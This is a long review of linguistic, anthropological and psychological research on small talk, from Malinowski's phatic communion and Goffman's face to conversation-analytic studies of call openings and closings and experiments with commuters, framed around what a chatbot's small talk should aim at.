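# What small talk is for, and what a chatbot should aim at when it makes small talk

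## What small talk is, and the idea that it serves relationships

Small talk is informal talk on safe, light subjects such as the weather, the weekend or the journey to work. Linguists and anthropologists have studied it for about a century, often under the name "phatic communion", which the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski coined in 1923. Chatbots now make small talk, and their developers have mostly judged it by how engaging people find it or how long they keep talking. Whether those are sensible measures depends on what small talk is for, and scholars don't fully agree on that.

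Victoria University of Wellington's *Small talk*, a web page about recordings from New Zealand workplaces, gives a typical example. Jock and Pam meet in a corridor for the first time that day. He says "morning Pam", she answers "hi Jock nice day", and he replies "yeah great". Neither asked the other for anything or learned anything about the weather, which both could presumably see already. But the Wellington researchers report that workers who leave out this first greeting of the day can strike their colleagues as rude, so the exchange must have served some purpose.

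*The Indexical Voice*, a paper on what human and primate voices convey, quotes a similar example from the philosopher Charles Taylor. A passenger on a train in a hot country turns to a fellow traveller and says "Whew, it's hot." The other passenger already knew that it was hot and that the speaker found it so. Taylor thought the remark created a rapport between them. Malinowski had argued for much the same conclusion decades earlier.

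### Malinowski's phatic communion

Malinowski, who had done fieldwork in the Trobriand Islands near New Guinea, wanted to overturn the view that language exists mainly to express thoughts. In *Magic, Science and Religion and Other Essays* (1948), which reprints his 1923 text, he starts with a fishing expedition. Men in canoes shout short phrases such as "Pull in" and "Lift the net", and each phrase gets its meaning from the part it plays in the catch, so language here is a form of action. Idle chat is hard for this theory to explain, because people who gossip around a village fire after the day's work have no task for their words to belong to.

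Malinowski starts from the need for company. People want others around them, he wrote, but find another person's silence "alarming and dangerous". In his account, islanders take a stranger who cannot speak their language for an enemy and suspect a taciturn man of bad character. (He writes of "savages" throughout, in the manner of his time, but insists that Europeans in a drawing room do exactly the same.) A remark about the day, or the Melanesian greeting "Whence comest thou?", relieves the tension of facing each other in silence. Malinowski saw this as the first step towards fellowship, which people complete by eating together. After the greeting, they talk about their likes and dislikes, tell stories of no consequence and comment on what everyone can see. He called all this phatic communion, speech "in which ties of union are created by a mere exchange of words".

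In Malinowski's view, the tie between speakers comes from the give and take of talking. He did not think it came from the meaning of the words, which he considered almost irrelevant, or from a shared feeling, which he believed the phrases used in small talk seldom express. This is also how he fitted fireside chat into his general account. The talk has no outside situation to serve because it creates the situation, which is people being sociable together.

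People quote Malinowski's definition far more often than the remarks around it, which are much less cosy. He thought the speaker gets "the greater share of social pleasure and self-enhancement", while the listener sits through the other person's opinions and life history with thinly hidden impatience, waiting for a turn. The speaker still needs that half-hearted listener, and the benefits roughly even out only because the two swap roles. Malinowski called the sympathy expressed in this kind of talk "spurious" on one side, and he noticed that an occasional disagreement can create a bond of antipathy.

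Malinowski offered little evidence for this. His pages on phatic communion contain stock phrases but no actual conversation, and Robert Redfield, who wrote the introduction to the 1948 volume, conceded that Malinowski's papers contain "no proof, in any formal sense". The argument also fails to separate the claim that a few words relieve the strain of silence from the claim that they create a tie between the speakers. The first can be true without the second. Two strangers in a lift might both be glad of a remark about the rain but leave no more connected than before.

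Later linguists tended to keep the term "phatic communion" but drop the argument behind it. *How are you?* (Coupland, Coupland and Robinson, 1992) observes that they often treated phatic communion as a fixed type of talk, conventional and more or less empty of meaning.

### Contact without communion

The linguist Roman Jakobson adopted the word "phatic" and gave it a narrower, more technical sense. Jakobson (1960), in *Closing Statement*, divided any act of communication into six components: a speaker, a listener, a message, something the message refers to, a code that both parties know, such as English, and a contact. He used "contact" to mean "a physical channel and psychological connection" between the two people, which they need to start communicating and to continue. Each component has a matching function of language. Asking what a word means, for instance, serves the code. Jakobson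 described talk as phatic when it serves the contact by opening the channel, checking it, keeping it open or closing it.

His examples include "Hello, do you hear me?" and a listener's "um-hum" on the telephone. He also quoted a scene by Dorothy Parker in which a young couple keep repeating "here we are" to each other and get no further. He thought that infants acquire this function first and that it is the only one talking birds share with people. He added that hardly any message serves only one function, so calling a remark phatic means that its phatic function predominates.

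"Nice day" can both open a channel and build rapport between the speakers. A technician who says "Hello, do you hear me?" into a faulty line is doing only the first, which is the function Jakobson described. *Phatic, the* (Zuckerman, 2021), an encyclopedia entry by an anthropologist, therefore separates two senses of "phatic". "Communion" is talk that aims at rapport, and "contact" is getting and keeping someone's attention. The linguist Dell Hymes had seen the difference in the 1960s. In a passage that Coupland and colleagues quote, he wrote that "there may be a clear channel and no rapport".

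The two senses are easy to confuse because people often treat contact as a sign of affection. Zuckerman (2016), in *Phatic Violence?*, gives the everyday examples "We text all the time" and "She never calls". Scholars also confuse them. The anthropologist Julia Elyachar described women in Cairo who spend much of their time visiting one another, often just to be sociable, and so build a network of channels. Zuckerman finds her account mostly persuasive but objects that it sometimes treats the relationships as if they consisted of the channels. Contact may be necessary for some relationships, but that doesn't mean a relationship consists of contact or that more contact makes it better. This matters for measuring small talk, because the number and length of people's conversations measure only contact.

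### Hostile contact in Laos

Zuckerman's own fieldwork includes a case where contact has the opposite effect to the one we would expect from Malinowski's definition. Over fifteen months between 2013 and 2016, he filmed and played pétanque, the French game of boules, in the Lao city of Luang Prabang, where men gamble on it for beer or money. Players there speak of *saj jaa*, literally "to apply medicine", which he translates as "dosing" and which means using talk or noise to put an opponent off his shot.

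Zuckerman and a player he calls Bii were once playing for about twenty dollars, and a spectator, Can, had bet a small sum against them. As Bii prepared to throw, Can called out that Bii would overthrow the ball, but Bii made the shot. Later Can waited until Bii was winding up, then raised his hands and screamed, and this time Bii missed. The content of the first dose matters because it gets the player thinking about his throw. But the three people who helped Zuckerman transcribe the scream each heard something different, and all told him the words did not matter. One regular player called the scream "real dosing".

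Other doses use ordinary conversational moves that call for an answer. A player named Phuumii kept offering his opponent Taa bets, and answered questions that Taa had asked his own partner. Taa ignored almost all of it and won. Players admire this, and say that a man with a strong heart stays cool while others talk at him. When the stake is only beer, people put up with much worse. Zuckerman saw one man laugh after somebody hit him on the backside with a stick in the middle of a shot. Players describe this kind of distraction as joking, and many claim that gambling for beer builds friendship. Similar interruptions therefore count as greed in a game for money and as affection in a game for beer.

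This refutes the idea that contact alone produces a bond. It is weaker evidence against Malinowski, because a scream gives nobody a turn to speak, and his account centred on the change of roles between speaker and listener. He also allowed for bonds of antipathy. But he wrote of ties created by a "mere" exchange of words, and Phuumii was inviting a reply when he offered bets. If Taa had replied, the two men would have had an exchange, and it would have done Taa no good. So an exchange does not create a tie unless, at the least, both people take it as friendly.

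### What small talk tells people

The claim that small talk carries no information is harder to defend. Holmes (2000), writing in Justine Coupland's edited collection *Small Talk*, drew on 121 hours of recordings of 251 speakers in four New Zealand government departments. Her opening example looks as trivial as Jock and Pam's. Diana comes into Sally's office for the mail and remarks on the lovely day. Sally says they should be out in the sun, Diana replies that it is a pity about the work, and Sally asks after her children. Diana answers, "Much better thank goodness", and asks whether there is any mail.

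Holmes infers from this exchange that the children have been ill and that their illness has been a worry or an inconvenience. Diana may not want to discuss it, since she changes the subject at once. Because Diana is Sally's manager, the joke about the sun can be heard as a mild complaint from someone whose boss requires her to be indoors. Diana's reply about the work would be plain irony between equals, but from a manager it might also be a reminder. Holmes says nobody could be sure of these readings without knowing much more about the two women. Her recordings also probably underrepresent the small talk in the offices, because volunteers sometimes left the recorder off until what they regarded as the real start of a meeting.

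People also learn things from tone, even when the words are fixed. A former actor from Stanislavsky's theatre in Moscow told Jakobson that the director had once asked him to make forty different messages out of the Russian phrase for "this evening". The actor later recorded the phrase for some fifty situations, and Muscovite listeners correctly identified most of them. So Pam could have learned a fair amount about Jock's morning from the tone of "yeah great".

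One could revise Malinowski's theory to say that small talk informs people about each other and never about its topic. This version is better than the original and fits talk about the weather, but it doesn't fit the conversation about Diana's children, because their recovery was ordinary news that Sally had asked for.

Defining a kind of talk by what it lacks creates a further problem. Zuckerman complains that "phatic" has become a catch-all for whatever looks redundant, highly patterned or vacant. An analyst finds no information in a remark, concludes that it must be there to create social ties, and looks no further. But the analyst may simply not have understood the remark. Even a truly empty remark might be a habit, a way to fill time or an attempt to annoy, so the analyst still has to show that it served a relationship.

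### Small talk in the middle of work

Coupland and colleagues also object to the word "mere". Calling small talk a lesser form of communication requires a full form to compare it with, which would have to be factual, practical, serious and wholly frank. They doubt that anyone talks like that. Even in the most businesslike encounter, people are also managing their relationship and showing what sort of person they are. They see phatic communion as a potential of talk in many settings, which becomes prominent when relational goals outweigh the commitment to facts and to getting things done. This can happen at the edges of a conversation or in the middle of one.

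The words alone do not decide whether a remark is small talk. Coupland and colleagues studied how elderly people answered a scripted "How are you?" at the start of interviews about their medical experiences. The question is usually a greeting between neighbours, but in an interview about health it might be the first real question, and the person answering has to work out which it is. The two people may not agree, and one of them can switch from one interpretation to the other halfway through an utterance.

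The Wellington researchers describe a continuum from core business talk to phatic communion, and they found that most workplace conversations move rapidly back and forth along it. In one recording, Tom goes to his superior, Greg, to ask for Friday off. He first mentions the great weather and asks whether Greg got away skiing at the weekend. Greg says he did and immediately asks how he can help, and Tom then makes his request. Greg ended the small talk, and the researchers note that superiors generally decide how long it lasts and what it may be about.

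The continuum is useful, but it can mislead readers into thinking that talk becomes less practical as it becomes more social. Tom's question about skiing was friendly, and it also prepared the ground for a request. Holmes calls talk "inherently multifunctional", and a single line from task to chat cannot show that one sentence serves two functions. Coupland and colleagues instead use two dimensions: how far relational goals are in the foreground, and how committed the speakers seem to openness and truth. They warn that even this is crude, because no conversation stays at one point on the diagram.

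### Face

We still need to explain why people who want to be on good terms choose to talk about the weather, and the sociologist Erving Goffman's account of conversation helps. In *Interaction Ritual* (1967), Goffman says that in any encounter a person takes a "line", a pattern of words and behaviour that conveys his view of the situation and of everyone in it, especially himself. "Face" is the positive social value he effectively claims through that line. It depends on the other people present, who can go along with the claim or damage it with an unguarded glance.

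People in conversation normally protect their own face and one another's. This produces what Goffman calls a "working" acceptance, in which everyone lets everyone else's line stand for the time being, whatever they privately think. It also allows a more charitable view of Malinowski's spurious sympathy. A listener who says "oh, how awful" about a delayed train may not feel much, but is still treating the speaker as someone whose troubles deserve notice.

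Goffman also explains awkward silence differently from Malinowski, who finds silence threatening because a silent stranger might be an enemy. For Goffman, an undue lull is embarrassing because it may suggest that two people have nothing in common, or that one of them lacks the composure to think of something to say. His explanation fits colleagues in a corridor better, since they have no reason to fear each other. But speaking is risky too, because whoever volunteers a remark, however commonplace, may meet with indifference, seem forward, or put the listener in an awkward position. Talking about the weather keeps these risks low. Pam can say that it is a nice day without boasting or prying, and Jock can agree without embarrassing either of them. Greetings and farewells have a similar but more specialised function, which is to show how a relationship stands when people meet and when they part.

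Goffman wrote that keeping face is ordinarily "a condition of interaction, not its objective", and he compared studying it to learning the traffic rules, which doesn't show you where anyone is going. Face can explain why small talk is so agreeable and cautious, but not why Jock and Pam would want to talk in the first place. To explain that, we still need something like Malinowski's need for company, or the simpler fact that they work in the same building and will have to deal with each other again.

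### A working definition

Given these objections, small talk is best defined as informal talk about safe, light subjects, mainly for social rather than practical purposes.

"Main" leaves room for other purposes, as in the news about Diana's children and Tom's day off. Because the definition depends on the balance of purposes across a stretch of talk, there will be borderline cases, such as Tom's. "Purpose" matters because a friendly remark that falls flat is still small talk, even though it has created no tie. A dose on the pétanque court is not small talk, because the speaker wants to make a man miss. Neither is "Hello, do you hear me?" on a bad line, where the speaker wants only to know whether the line works. "Social" covers more than making friends. Most small talk starts no friendship, and much of it keeps up an acquaintance that neither person wants to deepen. What counts as "safe"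 and "light" depends on who is talking. A question about someone's children is light between most colleagues, but may not be when a child is seriously ill.

Malinowski defined phatic communion as speech that creates ties, which made it hard to ask whether small talk does create them. The definition used here leaves that question open, so researchers can measure who gains from small talk and how much.

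## How a small-talk exchange works, from greeting to goodbye

Most of what researchers know about the mechanics of small talk comes from conversation analysis, the turn-by-turn study of recorded talk to find how speakers organise it together. The sociologists Harvey Sacks and Emanuel Schegloff, who helped found the field in the 1960s, worked largely with telephone calls. People on the telephone can't see each other, so a sound recording contains every cue they gave each other.

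### Getting started

Schegloff (1986), in *The routine as achievement*, drew on the openings of about 450 phone calls. In one of them, Nancy answers the phone with "hello", Hyla says "hi", and Nancy says "hi" back. Hyla asks how she is, and Nancy says she is fine and asks the same question. Hyla says she is okay, and Nancy says "good" slightly before Hyla finishes. After a short pause, Nancy asks what's doing.

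The two women seem to be following a routine without much thought. Schegloff easily found four more calls, all between different people, that matched one another almost word for word for eight to ten turns. He thought such close matches would be far harder to find in nearly any other part of conversation.

But each pair of turns does something different. The ring is a summons and Nancy's "hello" answers it, which shows Hyla that the line works and that somebody is ready to talk. It also gives Hyla a voice to recognise. Hyla's "hi" then lets Nancy hear her voice, and by replying "hi" rather than "who's this?" Nancy claims to recognise it. The greetings make them partners in a conversation, and the two "how are you"s give each woman an early chance to make how she is doing the first topic.

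You can tell a lot about a relationship from how a caller handles recognition. A caller who says only "hi" is claiming to be close enough to be recognized from one syllable. Other callers say the answerer's name with a rising tone, such as "Hello, Marylin?" Marylin can say yes, and the caller then gives her own name, so nobody has to admit to not recognizing a voice.

Schegloff called the routine an achievement because either speaker could have departed from it at almost any turn. In one call, Joan picked up before the first ring had ended. Her caller, Cheryl, asked whether she had been sitting by the phone, and Joan was soon explaining about her fried rice. In another, Bernie asked Dina how she was, and she replied that she had called him the night before. Several turns later, when they had mostly settled that, she asked how he was, stressing the words as if neither of them had asked yet.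 In another call Schegloff had heard, the answerer picked up in tears, which set the direction of the talk before the caller had spoken.

It also matters when someone breaks from the usual opening. Callers normally bring up the first topic, often their reason for calling, after the second "how are you" exchange. Either person may break in sooner, and the sooner they do, the more urgent the matter seems. Agnes waited until her friend asked how she was before reporting a small operation on her toe. Anna heard Betty's voice and, without greeting her, demanded to know where she had been. So when Hyla and Nancy finish the opening without either breaking in, each has passed up several chances to say that something is wrong.

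These examples show that people can leave the routine and that others respond when they do. But we can't tell from them how often people follow it by choice, and habit is probably often the reason.

### Answering "how are you"

According to Schegloff, answering "fine" or "okay" on the telephone closes the subject and lets both people move on. "Terrific" and "awful" both keep it open, because the other person has to ask what happened, so some people avoid these answers when they don't feel like explaining. Tone matters more than wording, so someone who says "wonderful" in a miserable voice is likely to hear "what's wrong?" Gail Jefferson, another early conversation analyst, found that "pretty good", especially after a slight delay, can hint at trouble without bringing it up. For example, Agnes said she was "pretty good" just before she mentioned her toe.

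People who meet in person seem to expect more. *How to Begin* (Pillet-Shore, 2018) reviews research on face-to-face openings, including 496 that Pillet-Shore collected from video recordings made in the United States. She found that people often treat a bare "good" as an inadequate answer. In one case, the person who asked immediately guessed, "just come from work?", and got a short account of the afternoon and a visit to a book fair. In another, Peg had just had coffee with her ex-boyfriend, and her friend Dan asked how it was. Peg said it was good. After a brief pause, Dan shouted her name to rebuke her for telling him so little.

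The difference makes sense, since someone who walks through a door has visibly come from somewhere. But Dan also felt entitled to the story because he was a friend and knew about the ex-boyfriend. A colleague who shouted at Peg in the same way would have been overstepping.

Greetings also vary with the relationship. Pillet-Shore found that people draw out their greetings, raise their pitch and smile audibly to show they are pleased to see someone, and that longer absences call for more elaborate greetings. A flat "hi" may be fine between people who last met an hour ago but seem a little cold after a year.

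### Finding a topic

The linguist John Laver, in *Communicative Functions of Phatic Communion* (1975), thought that small talk after a greeting does three jobs. It keeps silence from seeming threatening, which was Malinowski's point, and it gets the conversation moving before anyone has to say anything important. It also lets the speakers work out how formal to be and where each stands. Laver divided the remarks into those about surroundings both people share, such as the weather, those about the speaker and those about the listener.

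Pillet-Shore found the same sort of material in her recordings. People got a first topic from what one of them had just been doing, something they could see, taking off coats and finding seats, or their last meeting. One woman welcomed a friend home, told her that they had missed her at the Superbowl, and then said she had talked to Kay about "those coasters". That topic would work only with this friend, because it continued an earlier conversation.

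A neutral remark about something visible can sound like criticism if the thing belongs to the other person. When Jane turned up dressed entirely in grey, her friends remarked on it ("gray on gray") without adding an opinion. She laughed, explained that she had needed a sweatshirt and this was all she could find, and asked "Is it bad". This helps explain why other speakers in Pillet-Shore's recordings regularly rushed to add a compliment. Jess, for example, noticed a friend's new haircut when she arrived at the friend's flat, and she mentioned it and quickly said that she loved it. The weather is a better subject partly because nobody present is responsible for it.

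A remark becomes a topic only when somebody else takes it up. Pillet-Shore describes a study by Leelo Keevallik of eleven young people who spent a day clearing dung out of a sheep stable. They occasionally commented on what they saw, and some comments started a conversation while others remained self-talk. A comment was more likely to start a conversation if the speaker said it loudly enough and looked at someone, and if what they had noticed was odd enough to be worth a reply.

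One of the office recordings from Victoria University of Wellington shows how a topic can start. Meg and Iona are discussing a project, and Meg says she took some articles home because she wanted them "for my varsity". Iona says only "mm". When Meg mentions her varsity notes again, Iona asks whether she is studying at the moment. Meg says she is in the second year of a master's degree, Iona remarks that it's hard, and soon Meg is back to photocopying. Meg offered the subject twice without insisting on it, so Iona could have let it go again and kept talking about the articles.

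### Surgeons and their patients

Hudak and Maynard (2011), in *An interactional approach to conceptualising small talk in medical interactions*, defined this kind of exchange more strictly. They studied routine consultations between orthopaedic surgeons and older patients, and found it very hard to identify small talk simply as whatever was not medical. They narrowed the search to "topicalised small talk", a line of talk unrelated to the two people's roles as surgeon and patient. It concerns either the life of one or both of them or a neutral subject, such as the weather, that people could discuss anywhere. Both people have to contribute, so a surgeon's remark about the rain does not count if the patient only says "mm" and points at his knee.

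Topics for small talk can come from the paperwork. *Being in Place*, a study of first visits to cancer specialists, describes an oncologist who asked a patient what he did for a living while filling in his record. The man sold coffee for a company whose brand the doctor knew, and they began to chat about it. Maynard and Hudak (2008), in *Small talk, high stakes*, write that such talk lets doctor and patient turn their attention away from the task at hand. That may be a relief to a frightened patient, but it could also be a way to put off something the patient wants to ask.

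Hudak and Maynard found much more topicalised small talk in visits with White patients than in visits with African American patients. They called the analysis exploratory and chose their sample for a purpose rather than at random, so the size of the difference may not hold elsewhere. Because it takes two people to make a topic, we also can't tell from a low count who held back. The surgeon may have offered less small talk, or the patient may have had reasons not to take it up.

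Later evidence suggests that class is part of the explanation. In *Parent Race and Communication During Elective Pediatric Surgery Consultations*, clinicians made 2.3 fewer chatty remarks per visit with Black parents than with White parents, but the gap was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the parents' other characteristics. Black parents made 1.7 fewer such remarks than White parents did. Adjusting for education as well as other characteristics cut this difference to 0.9, but the margin of error, from 2.2 fewer to 0.4 more, is too wide to rule out a remaining difference. *What are the underlying reasons behind socioeconomic differences in doctor‐patient communication* describes doctors in head and neck cancer clinics as much colder towards patients of lower social standing, with very little small talk at the start or end of a visit. Even if education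 or class explains the whole racial gap, the patients affected still get less friendly talk.

### Strangers

People who have never met have no shared topic to return to, so they have to find out who the other person is. Svennevig (2014), in *Direct and indirect self-presentation in first conversations*, found that they often do this in three moves. One person asks for some personal information, the other gives it, and the first responds to it. Suppose Ann asks Ben what he does, Ben says he teaches chemistry in Leeds, and Ann says her brother went to university there. Ann's question shows an interest in Ben, his ready answer shows that he is willing to cooperate, and her response claims some common ground with him.

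The third move is easy to leave out. If Ann had gone straight from chemistry to asking whether Ben was married, she would have learned the same facts but sounded like an official questioning him.

Svennevig also describes a less direct method, in which people reveal something about themselves when the topic gives them an occasion. Meg did this with her master's degree, although she and Iona already knew each other. The other person doesn't have to ask and can choose not to follow up.

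Pillet-Shore found that people much prefer to offer their own name than to ask for someone else's, and that if somebody present knows both strangers, everyone expects that person to introduce them. So a stranger at a party can ask what you do, but would usually give their own name rather than ask for yours.

### Getting out again

To end a conversation, two people need to agree that they have finished. Schegloff and Sacks (1973), in *Opening Up Closings*, pointed out that whenever one speaker finishes, the other may speak next, and if neither does, it seems like one of them is staying silent. So they can't finish just by stopping. Instead they exchange goodbyes, where the first proposes ending the conversation and the second accepts.

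Speakers usually prepare for a goodbye with a pre-closing, a turn such as "well, anyway" that offers to end the conversation without yet ending it, because a sudden "bye" would cut off anything the other person still meant to say. "Okay" and "so" also work, particularly with falling pitch and at the end of a topic. The speaker uses the turn to show that they have nothing to add. If the other person has nothing to add either, they can reply "okay", and the goodbyes follow. If they do have something, they can raise it then, and the conversation continues. Schegloff and Sacks stressed that the first "okay" is only a possible pre-closing, since the next speaker decides whether it leads to a goodbye.

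In one of their calls, Theresa says that things always work out for the best. Dorrinne agrees and says "alright Tess", Theresa says "okay", and they exchange a goodbye and a goodnight. Theresa's proverb helps end the topic because it is hard to disagree with and leaves little to discuss.

Speakers can also give a reason for stopping, and they often present it as being for the other person's benefit. Schegloff and Sacks noticed that people base these reasons on what they learned at the start of the call. Cheryl had heard about the fried rice, so she could easily have ended the call by telling Joan to go and eat her lunch.

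A silence doesn't necessarily mean that a conversation is over. Pillet-Shore reports a study by Elliott Hoey of what people do after talk lapses. Some began to close the conversation and some found a new subject, but his figures suggest that people prefer to continue with what they had been talking about.

### What parting talk promises

Even when both speakers agree to stop, one can feel dismissed. Laver thought that people use small talk at the end of a meeting partly to show that they aren't leaving out of boredom or dislike, which is why they mention a bus to catch or say "I mustn't keep you." They also use it to strengthen the relationship for next time, by saying how nice it was to meet, sending greetings to the family, and making plans.

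These plans can be very vague. In another recording from Victoria University of Wellington, Jon and May pass on the stairs, and Jon says that he hasn't seen her for a while and that they "must have lunch sometime". May agrees and tells him to give her a ring, but neither names a day. Jon has acknowledged that they have been out of touch and said that he would like to see more of her, and May has agreed while leaving the next step to him. The exchange has probably done them some good even if the lunch never happens, although Jon can't keep suggesting lunch indefinitely without arranging it.

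Some plans made at the end of a conversation change how the next one begins. Schegloff describes a call in which a mother tells her son Ed that she will ring back in about a minute. When the phone rings, he answers "hi" instead of "hello" because he is sure who it is. She says hello, mentions that she has got some more coffee, and goes straight on to a visit they had made the night before. Neither asks how the other is, because the end of the first call had made most of the usual opening unnecessary.

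### Who may start and who may stop

Either party could make most of the moves described so far, but at work rank limits who may make them. Superiors control the length and subject of small talk, and the researchers at Victoria University of Wellington found that they also tend to start it. In one recording a manager, Hana, is briefing her assistant, Beth, on the jobs to be done. After explaining that a Friday panel is off, Hana says it's nice to have Beth back. Beth says she had a very good holiday, and Hana asks where she went. Hana has started a break between one piece of business and the next. Beth might well have had to wait a long time for a chance to bring up her holiday herself.

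Laver suggested a convention for speakers of unequal rank, in which the superior may remark on the other person while the subordinate keeps to remarks about himself. Hana followed it, but Tom broke it when he asked Greg about skiing before requesting his Friday off, and Greg cut the chat short. Rank may not be the only reason, since Tom had come into Greg's office to ask a favour, and a busy colleague of Tom's own grade might have hurried him along too.

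Subordinates still benefit from small talk. The Wellington researchers note that it can soften an order and make it easier for a worker to challenge someone more powerful. Who may speak also depends on more than rank. On the telephone, the caller normally gets to choose the first topic because they made the call.

### How much talk, and about what

These conventions also depend on where people come from. *Phone Openings, "Gendered" Talk, and Conversations About Illness* describes a call that Beach, its author, made in about 1980 to Schegloff, whom he had never met. Beach opened with "How are you today", and after a silence of 1.8 seconds Schegloff said, "You must be from the midwest." Beach was calling from Nebraska and had grown up in Iowa. He reconstructed the call from memory some sixteen years later, so the exact length of the silence is unreliable, but the two men did use the phrase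 differently. Schegloff thought "how are you" belonged mainly between people who knew each other, while Beach had used it with a stranger as ordinary politeness.

Elsewhere strangers may not be expected to talk at all. The anthropologist Keith Basso's *"To Give Up on Words"* (1970) describes a Western Apache community in Arizona where people saw no need to hurry into conversation with someone new, and suspected anyone who did of wanting something. One man told Basso about two strangers on a cattle crew who worked and camped together for three days without speaking. On the fourth evening one of them said that he had been watching the other man and knew he was all right, and after that they talked a lot. The story counts against Malinowski's view that people everywhere find a stranger's silence alarming, because these two men used the silence to decide whether they wanted to be acquainted.

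Safe subjects also vary by culture. In the Melanesian greeting Malinowski describes, the speaker asks where the other person has come from, and in a common Chinese greeting, whether they have eaten. An English stranger on a train might find either question rather personal, though "how are you" is no less personal if taken literally.

Small talk can be scarce for reasons other than custom. *The Structure of Clinical Consultation* found almost no ritual talk at the beginning or end of consultations between doctors and patients who were speaking English as a foreign language. The researchers suspected that the doctors kept it short to reduce the risk of misunderstanding. Small talk relies on tone and hints, which are among the harder things to manage in a second language.

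### What to look for in a transcript

An analyst can judge a partner in small talk by checking for the following moves. The right amount of talk and the right subjects depend on the setting and the people involved.

- At the greeting, the partner returns the greeting and answers any "how are you" before raising other business, unless the business is urgent.
- After "terrific" or "awful", the partner's next turn asks about it. After a hesitant "pretty good", the partner leaves room for more before changing the subject.
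- The first topic comes from the setting, from something the other person has just said or from an earlier meeting. A remark about the other person's looks or belongings includes a kind word in the same turn.
- When the other person mentions something about their own life, the partner replies with a comment or question that would make no sense without it. With a stranger, this reply comes before the next question.
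- If the other person gives a topic only "mm" or "yeah" twice running, the partner drops it.
- Before saying goodbye, the partner offers a pre-closing and deals with anything new that the other person then brings up.
- When the other person offers a pre-closing, the partner either passes in turn or raises something that still needs saying, and does not start a fresh topic just to fill the gap.
- The last few turns give a reason for stopping, express some pleasure in the meeting or mention the next one, if the two people expect to meet again.

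## What small talk does for the people who make it

In *Small talk acts like social glue*, Robles writes that small talk is "how strangers become friends, and how communities are built". Most experiments on small talk test whether people feel better shortly after a chat, not whether they become friends or whether communities form.

Mood, relationships and belonging are three distinct outcomes of small talk. Mood is how someone feels during a conversation or soon after it. A relationship is between two particular people, and includes things such as whether they trust each other or would do each other a favour next month. Belonging is the feeling of being part of a wider group, such as an office or a street. Jock's greeting in the corridor might cheer Pam up without making her like him any better. A man who nods to a dozen neighbours can feel he belongs on his street without being friends with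 any of them.

Psychologists have often treated the last two as one. *The Need for Social Embeddedness* (Gabriel and Schneider, 2024) argues that research on belonging has dealt almost entirely with bonds between two people, mostly romantic ones. It argues that people also need to feel part of a larger collective, often without being aware of this need. If so, a questionnaire that asks people how much they belong may miss part of the answer.

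### Commuters and strangers

In 2014, the psychologists Nicholas Epley and Juliana Schroeder published the best-known experiments, which they ran on trains and buses around Chicago. They randomly assigned commuters to connect with a stranger, keep to themselves or do what they normally did. The commuters who talked reported the most pleasant journeys. The researchers asked other commuters only to predict how each journey would feel, and these commuters expected talking to be the least pleasant.

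Schroeder, Lyons and Epley repeated the experiment in *Hello, stranger?* (2021) with a larger sample, 383 people travelling into or out of London. Each person got a card with one of three instructions, similar to those in the earlier experiment. Before the journey, they predicted how happy, sad and pleasant it would be compared with normal, and afterwards they rated how it had been, on scales from −3 to 3. Commuters told to have a conversation averaged 0.89 afterwards, against 0.35 for solitude and 0.41 for a normal commute. These gaps are 0.55 and 0.50 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call medium-sized effects. The talkers also felt they had learned more, and they did not report getting less done.

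Even the people who did what they always did rated the journey as better than normal, so taking part in the study, or the promise of a gift card, may have cheered everyone up a little. Comparing the groups removes that effect, but not the effect of people dropping out. About 11 per cent of those who drew the conversation card dropped out on the platform, compared with about 1 per cent of those who drew solitude, so the result probably applies less to people who dread such conversations. Of those who stayed in the conversation group, 22 per cent never talked to anyone, and the average includes them, so it may understate the benefit of talking. Most of them said they'd had trouble finding somebody to talk to, not that they'd been turned away.

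The card also included suggestions to ask where the other person lived or what they did for a living, and to get to know them a little. Such a conversation is closer to the first conversations between strangers that Svennevig described than to a remark about the weather.

Londoners, unlike the Chicago commuters, correctly expected talking to be the most pleasant option, and only slightly underestimated how pleasant it would be. The researchers traced the difference to the instructions. In London they had accidentally used an early draft that asked people to imagine having a conversation, while the Chicago version asked them to imagine *trying* to have one. When the researchers tested both wordings on 148 commuters, those who imagined having a conversation predicted a score of 1.00, and those who imagined trying to have one predicted 0.48. People seem to worry more about starting a conversation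 than about the conversation itself.

If fear of a rebuff keeps strangers quiet, a signal of willingness to talk ought to help. Yen, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *The Nudge Effect of “Happy to Chat” Badges*, showed 1,738 adults in England computer-generated pictures of strangers, some of whom wore a badge with those words. Respondents found the badge wearers friendlier and more trustworthy, and were more inclined to smile or nod at them, but were not significantly more inclined to start a conversation. People answering an online survey may not know what they would do on the street. Still, the result suggests that fear of a rebuff isn't the only thing keeping strangers quiet.

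The Psychologist pointed out that regular commuters might also avoid a first chat for fear of having to talk to the same person every morning. That fear may be sensible, and an experiment that lasts for one journey can't measure this drawback or show whether the two passengers ever spoke again.

The commuter studies leave out the people who were approached, who never agreed to take part. Epley and Schroeder studied both sides of the conversation in a waiting room. According to the University of Washington's *Happiness lecture*, both the people who started conversations and the people they approached were happier after chatting, and the wait seemed shorter.

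### What people enjoy in it

Recent experiments give some support to Malinowski's view that the give and take of talking matters more than the words, at least for enjoyment. In *Conversations About Boring Topics Are More Interesting Than We Think*, Trinh, Thio and Klein (2026) report nine experiments with 1,800 people in all. In the first, they paired 100 people at a French university laboratory so that one was interested in a topic, such as sport or history, and the other generally found it boring. Each pair discussed the topic by video for five minutes. The partners who found the topic boring enjoyed the conversation more than they had expected and said they would be happy to talk again (ScienceAlert, *Getting Stuck in a Boring Conversation Could Have a Surprising Benefit*). The interested partners had predicted their own enjoyment fairly well.

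The same thing happened when both people found the topic dull, so one partner's enthusiasm can't explain it. Trinh and her coauthors also compared people who had a live conversation with people who read a transcript or watched a recording of it. They concluded that having to listen and reply holds people's attention whatever the subject, and that people can't easily foresee this because they know the topic in advance but not how the conversation will go.

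People can enjoy a conversation more than they feared and still not enjoy it much. The researchers expected dull topics to be less fun than interesting ones. They measured enjoyment, interest and the wish for another conversation, so their results concern mood and provide little evidence about how the pair's relationship would develop.

Malinowski's claim that the speaker gets most of the pleasure has less support. Sandstrom, Tseng and colleagues (2016), in *Talking Less during Social Interactions Predicts Enjoyment*, used a phone app to collect data on 473 everyday conversations among 36 people, and found that people enjoyed conversations more when they did a smaller share of the talking. This was a small pilot study that covered all sorts of conversation, not just small talk. People may also have talked less because they were already enjoying listening to the other person.

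Research on deeper talk poses a more serious challenge. Kardas, Kumar and Epley had strangers discuss personal matters and compared how the strangers felt with what they had predicted. Their paper, *Overly Shallow?*, first published in 2021, contains 12 experiments with more than 1,800 participants. People expected these conversations to be more awkward, less enjoyable and less connecting than they were, mainly because they underestimated how much the other person would care about what they revealed. They made better predictions about talking to close friends and family, whose interest they could count on.

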